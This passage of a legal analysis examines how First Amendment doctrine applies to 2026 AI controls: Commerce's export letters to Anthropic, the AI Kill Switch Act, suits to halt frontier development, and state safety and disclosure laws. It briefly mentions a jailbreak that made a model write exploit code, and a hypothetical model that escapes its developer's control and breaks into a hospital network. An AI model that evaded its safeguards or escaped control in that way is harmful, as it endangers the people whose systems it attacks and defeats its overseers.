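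An approval law designed to follow *Freedman* might give the agency 30 days to review a developer's model and test results. If the agency found a specified danger, it would have to ask a judge to block the release, and the judge would have to rule within a few weeks. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Such a law would be much easier to defend than an open-ended review, but it would require the agency to collect convincing evidence quickly. A court that applied only *FW/PBS* might allow the law to put more of the burden on the developer.

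Keeping the standards current would also be hard. Mark and Scher calculate that a new federal rule may need two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days or more of public comment between them. A test could become obsolete before the agency adopted it. They suggest that Congress exempt AI rules from some of these steps, but an agency that changed its standards too casually would be easier to accuse of making them up as it went along.

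They advised Congress to pass a new statute because no agency clearly had the power to license AI models, but nine months later the Commerce Department used an old statute.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. The order expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing", according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic announced its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on June 9 and received a letter from the Commerce Department three days later.

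The letter required Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone.

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without the public process required for a regulation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to control computer chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons.

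The trigger was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make Fable find flaws in software and write code that demonstrated how to exploit them. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

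On June 26 Commerce partly eased its restrictions in a second letter. The letter allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it did not exempt Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the approved users were organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

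Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on standards for future releases. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

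#### Would the letter have passed *Freedman*?

If the First Amendment protected access to the models, it is hard to see how the letter could have satisfied *Freedman*. Commerce published no standard for deciding which models needed a license, and it did not restrict similar models from other companies. It also set no deadline for deciding. Spencer Fane notes that the June 30 letter does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal if Commerce imposes the requirement again. The firm isn't neutral, because it represented a company that sued over the controls, but Rozenshtein, who thought Commerce had a plausible legal basis for acting, also called the first letter "standardless".

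The government also did not have to go to court. The models were unavailable for 18 days, and no judge ruled on whether Commerce had a good enough reason. In 1971, by comparison, the Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 17 days after the first article appeared.

The government would answer that *Freedman* doesn't apply because it was controlling a dangerous technology, not reviewing speech. It could add that a jailbreak is an emergency, and that preventing serious cyberattacks justified taking the models offline for a few weeks. The emergency argument grows weaker the longer the shutdown lasts. It also depends on how much the shutdown achieved. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that two Chinese companies released comparable models for download around the time of the ban. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated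 cyberattack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview.

#### OpenAI's limited release

On the same day as the partial exemption, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a "small group of trusted partners", whose identities it had shared with the government. According to Semafor, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release to government-approved users. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and the best way to make the model more broadly available within weeks.

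A government request is not ordinarily a prior restraint, because the company can refuse. But the Supreme Court considers how officials act as well as how they describe their actions. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and thanked them in advance for cooperating. The commission couldn't ban a book, but it reminded the distributors that it could recommend prosecution. The Court treated the notices as unconstitutional censorship.

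OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's best models were offline by government order, so it had an obvious reason to agree. A developer relying on *Bantam Books* would still need evidence that officials had threatened it, openly or implicitly. It would also have to show that releasing a model is speech, whereas nobody doubted that the books in that case were speech.

### Which theory fits the export controls?

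Anthropic's customers typed questions and received answers, and the weights never left Anthropic's servers. The theory that weights are speech would therefore not help a customer who wanted Fable back. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have affected foreign employees at Anthropic, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

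The theory that outputs are speech fits much better. An American lawyer who used Fable to research a case lost access to its answers, much as the addressee in *Lamont* lost his mail. A foreign national living in the United States could make the same complaint, but a software developer in Toronto could not. The developer's American employer may have a claim if it needs his work to receive or publish something.

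The government could reply that it never ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. The company did that because it couldn't tell them from foreign users. This reply is weak if officials knew Americans would lose access, and an order that gives a global company 90 minutes leaves it few other options. The better defense is that the order didn't depend on what users asked about. It blocked foreigners' harmless requests along with their requests for exploit code, which makes it look content-neutral and suggests the *O'Brien* test. But blocking harmless requests also makes the order look careless. The new filter eventually dealt with the jailbreak while leaving the model available for other uses.

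Calling access an "export" was also questionable. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had said in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

EFF defended access to AI tools on free speech grounds. It also raised concerns that fit prior-restraint doctrine better than its comparison with encryption code does. It said that officials can easily abuse export controls and that models with abilities similar to Anthropic's faced only voluntary testing. It added that security teams lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do.

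### Why Legion's lawsuit produced no ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software helps attorneys draft documents and manage cases, had built its platform around Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

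*Legion LegalTech v. United States* seems to have been about the limits of Commerce's power, not speech. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists claims under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion also argued in its complaint that no export classification covers cloud access to a model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Neither account mentions a First Amendment claim.

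This was a sensible strategy. Courts generally avoid constitutional questions when they can, and a judge who agreed that remote access isn't an export could have canceled the order without deciding whether a chatbot's answers are speech. The one drawback was that Legion gave up another way to get a hearing, a First Amendment claim. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that exemption doesn't stop judges from hearing constitutional claims.

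Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls and Legion regained access to the model, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Legion might have been able to continue, because a court can keep a case alive when the government stops doing something but remains free to start again, and Commerce had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But Legion had little reason to keep paying for the lawsuit once it could use the model.

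The government also backed down in *Progressive* before a higher court could issue a lasting decision, and something similar happened in *Bernstein*. This helps the current challenger but leaves the next one with no precedent to rely on.

### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

Anthropic did sue the government on First Amendment grounds in 2026, but over being labeled a "supply chain risk". The company had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In February the Department of War (the Defense Department) applied the label, which would effectively have barred government agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* reports that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech and issued a preliminary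 injunction.

The speech at issue in *Anthropic v. Department of War* is the company's public statements about how the military should use AI. A court can rule on that First Amendment claim without deciding whether weights or outputs are speech. A tractor maker could bring the same claim if the Pentagon blacklisted it for criticizing a war. The injunction is therefore a poor precedent for a developer that wants to publish weights or challenge a limit on a model's outputs.

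If an approval rule has vague standards, an official could refuse a license to punish a critic, which is one of the main reasons courts insist on clear standards. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June controls on Anthropic. That doesn't prove Commerce was retaliating, since Hegseth runs a different department and the jailbreak was real. But a statute with published criteria would have made it easier to test whether the controls were retaliatory.

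A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside testing and with protections against political favoritism.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow down or turn off a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could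 cost a company $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the year.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) doesn't require approval before release. It lets the department issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), such incidents include a loss of control over a system but not mishaps during structured testing.

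A shutdown order would nevertheless stop a model's future answers because of something it did in the past. That resembles *Near*, in which Minnesota tried to silence a newspaper because of its earlier issues. The government would prefer a comparison with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't bar New York from closing an adult bookstore that people were using for prostitution, since the closure had nothing to do with the books.

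*Arcara* is the better precedent if a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into a hospital's network, because the break-in isn't speech. *Near* is more relevant if the incident is the model telling many users something dangerous. The bill's emergency measures include moving an operation that relies on a model to an earlier version, which would interfere less with lawful use than a full shutdown.

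Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that kill switch proposals leave it unclear who would decide on a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. A judge applying *Near* or *Freedman* would want to know the same things, and how quickly a developer could challenge an order. A requirement to build a shutdown mechanism is easier to defend than the power to use it, because an unused mechanism doesn't block any outputs.

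### Lawsuits to stop development

Courts, like agencies, can impose prior restraints. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They rely on the state's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits also want to bar AI systems from independently researching more capable ones.

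A judge's order can be a prior restraint even if the plaintiffs are private groups, because the order is government action. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), a real estate broker persuaded an Illinois court to stop a community group from handing out leaflets about him. The Supreme Court threw out the order as a prior restraint.

The companies could cite *Keefe* against the part of the request on deployment, but only if releasing a model is speech. The part on development fits either theory less well. A judge who stopped a training run would act before any finished weights or answers existed, so the companies would have to argue that training itself is expressive, as xAI did in Colorado. The nonprofits could also point out that not every injunction that affects speech is a prior restraint. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a buffer zone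 around an abortion clinic's entrances because a judge had ordered it in response to protesters' unlawful conduct, not their message.

That reply would work best for a narrow order, such as one against deploying agents that have repeatedly broken into other people's computers. The nonprofits want a much broader order that freezes all more capable models. This would keep people from getting harmless answers as well as dangerous ones, and if those answers are protected, a judge would have to explain why a narrower remedy wouldn't be enough.

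Florida's request comes closer to an approval rule. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in September the state's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from a third party. If the judge agreed, an outside reviewer might decide when OpenAI could proceed. *Freedman*'s questions about standards and deadlines would apply to that reviewer if the First Amendment covered the models. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida filed the motion and would not resume until it had added safeguards, so this dispute could also end before a judge has to answer those questions.

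## Do laws that require only disclosure or audits avoid both theories?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a safety law for the most powerful AI models. The laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans, report on new models and tell the state about serious accidents. Illinois also requires outside audits. A developer that complies can generally still publish its weights and let its model answer any question, so the theories that weights and outputs are speech offer little basis for challenging these laws. But a safety plan is written for people to read, so requiring a company to publish one raises a different First Amendment objection, to *compelled speech*.

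### What the three laws require

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations.

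According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

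The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* later replaced that text with rules much like California's. A developer could have used either theory against the original ban, but both are far less useful against the amended act.

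Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law firm Akerman says auditors will check each year whether developers follow their own stated protocols. The table draws on the texts of the California and New York laws and, for Illinois, on summaries by the law firms Mintz (*AI*, 2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

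| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Report on a new model | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before release |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million per violation |

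### Could any of them still stop a release?

California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework, and a framework may include promises about releases. Suppose a company's framework says it will never publish the weights of a model that gives working advice on nerve agents. If the company publishes those weights anyway, it could owe up to $1 million, and it might argue that the state is punishing it for publishing weights.

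California could answer that the company chose the rule. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers named a source after promising him confidentiality. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect them from his claim, partly because they had imposed the restriction on themselves. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish some kind of framework. But the law doesn't say when to withhold a model, and the company can drop its promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

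New York's law also makes large developers follow their own frameworks. A second rule in the law looks more like a license. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. If weights or outputs are speech, this is a condition on speaking, though a mild one, because the statement covers the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The law does not require officials to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

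A challenger might compare the fee to Minnesota's tax on paper and ink, which the Supreme Court struck down partly because it fell on a few large newspapers. New York's fee also falls on a few large companies. The state could cite *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), which allowed a parade permit fee that covered the cost of administering the permits and policing the parades. New York's defense would be weaker if officials used their power to add requirements to the statement. If they demanded proof that a model is safe and barred its release until they accepted that proof, the law would start to resemble the film licensing in *Freedman*.

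Illinois also requires developers to file statements and pay fees. Mintz's list of the law's key requirements doesn't include a ban on releasing dangerous models.

California might go further. In September 2026 Newsom set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Anthropic responded with a letter proposing that the attorney general be able to ask a court to pause a model that poses a near-term risk of catastrophic harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). The order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. OpenAI's own recommendations didn't support such orders. The proposal would give developers a reason to use both theories again, but the state would at least have to persuade a judge, as *Freedman* requires of film censors.

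### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In 1943, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. A developer that objects to publishing a safety framework therefore doesn't need to show that its weights or its model's answers are speech. The framework is speech, and the real argument is about how much justification the state needs. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

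- *Zauderer review* is the easiest for the state. The disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to a substantial government interest, without being unduly burdensome. In the 1985 case that gave the test its name, a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs.
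- *Central Hudson review* is a form of intermediate scrutiny for *commercial speech*, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and not be more extensive than necessary. In the original case, from 1980, New York had banned an electric utility from promoting the use of electricity, and the state lost.
- *Strict scrutiny* is the default when the government dictates what someone must say, unless the speech is commercial.

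Most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* review, so challengers try to show that it doesn't apply. They can cite *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*), a 2018 case about a California law that required pregnancy centers opposed to abortion to post notices about services that included abortion. The Supreme Court declined to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the subject was controversial.

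Courts disagree about how far that reasoning goes. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city rule requiring phone shops to warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, because the warning didn't make the shops take sides in a heated political controversy. Other rulings have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Some judges would also limit *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertisements, which would remove the state's easiest way to defend almost any AI disclosure law.

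### xAI's challenge to a California data law

AB 2013, a California law separate from SB 53, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it included copyrighted or personal information. The law has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

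xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries instead, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out. OpenAI's groups its data into broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. xAI has posted a similarly general disclosure while arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague.

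On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for the Central District of California refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He first found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. For instance, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

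xAI also tried to connect the disclosure rule to its chatbot's answers. It said California was indirectly trying to influence the opinions its models express "by targeting the data that goes into them". If that were true, the law would look like an attempt to control viewpoints. But xAI's evidence was a remark about biased data from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill. Bernal found nothing in the statute about steering outputs. Some customers might avoid a model because they thought its data was politically biased, he wrote, but they are entitled to do that.

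Bernal said he might be inclined to find that the summaries met the *Zauderer* test. He used *Central Hudson* anyway, because the Supreme Court has made only limited use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries do little for consumers or that the law requires more than necessary.

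The more general a summary the law allows, the less it burdens xAI and the less likely it is to expose a trade secret. But California has to show that the law does some good, and a summary that says only "public internet data" may not help anyone choose a chatbot.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on the free speech group's brief supporting the law, argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about products. xAI wants strict scrutiny. At the argument on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of November 28, the court had not published a decision. AB 2013 remained in force, and the trial court had paused its own proceedings.

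The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so it could uphold Bernal's order without saying much about other laws. A broader ruling could affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a worry Transformer explains in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The outcome in that headline is unlikely. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a safety group that filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer he thinks the judges will probably favor California.

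### Facts about data and judgments about risk

A win for AB 2013 wouldn't guarantee one for SB 53. A developer can look up when it collected its data, but it has to judge whether its model could help cause a catastrophe. An opponent of SB 53 would call that judgment an opinion, and could cite two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content in categories chosen by the state, including hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalization. A trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit decided that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. It suggested that a state could still make a company disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

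In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court considered a law that required online services to report how their products might harm children and what they would do about it. California pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because the law required businesses to "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content, and to reduce that risk. Confidentiality alone therefore doesn't protect SB 53's reports to the state from a First Amendment challenge.

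*X Corp.* gives California a fairly good defense of the duty to publish a framework. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly requires disclosure of existing policies. The case helps California less against a company that has no framework, because the law makes that company write one. Incident reports are easier to defend because they consist mainly of a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies.

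The duty to publish risk assessments is more vulnerable. It requires a developer to assess a danger and explain what it has done about it, much as the law in *NetChoice* did. California would reply that a weapon or an escaped model isn't a political topic like racism. It could also argue that the cancer warnings were different because they put the state's conclusion on a seller's product. Under SB 53, a developer may conclude that its model poses no catastrophic risk, as long as it doesn't make a materially false or misleading statement.

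That defense works better for a report on whether a model might break into a power company's network, which concerns the model's actions, than for one on whether it might explain how to make a nerve agent, which concerns its words. If a court accepted that a model's outputs are speech, the nerve agent report would look more like the ones in *NetChoice*, because the state would be asking a company to identify and reduce harmful speech. The outputs theory could therefore make even a disclosure law harder to defend, though a nerve agent recipe is a much narrower subject than content that might harm children.

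California would also have trouble defending SB 53 with Bernal's explanation of why AB 2013 concerns commercial speech. Training data affects how well a product works for its user, but most victims of a chemical attack would never have used the model that helped the attacker. SB 53's findings also emphasize public safety much more than helping customers choose products. The state could argue that customers care whether a supplier is reckless. If a judge disagreed, SB 53 would probably face strict scrutiny, and the developer could suggest that the state run its own tests instead of making companies publish theirs.

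SB 53 is better tailored than AB 2013 in one respect, because it lets developers remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Sokhansanj calls these provisions a "safety valve" against claims that the state is taking trade secrets. They should also help show that the law requires no more disclosure than necessary.

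An audit compels less speech from the developer if it mainly requires the developer to show its records to an outsider. The auditor mostly examines conduct, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised, and the report contains the auditor's conclusions. Requiring the developer to publish or endorse the findings would bring back the compelled speech objection.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also restrict some speech. Both prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban is easy to defend when a company lies to its customers, but harder when an executive plays down the danger in testimony against a bill, because the Supreme Court has refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. It did so in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned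 a man who lied about winning the Medal of Honor.

### No challenge to the frontier laws yet

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have challenged California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 on free speech grounds. The RAISE Act and most of SB 315 don't take effect until January 1, 2027. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but companies that had already published their safety plans have less reason to fight it in court.

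A Ninth Circuit ruling against AB 2013 would threaten SB 53 first, because only courts in the western states would have to follow it. New York is in the Second Circuit, which in 2001 used a lenient test to uphold a Vermont law requiring labels on light bulbs that contain mercury, even though the labels weren't correcting a misleading advertisement. Federal rules could face the same compelled speech objection from developers. Mintz describes a draft federal bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require disclosures and audits of its own.
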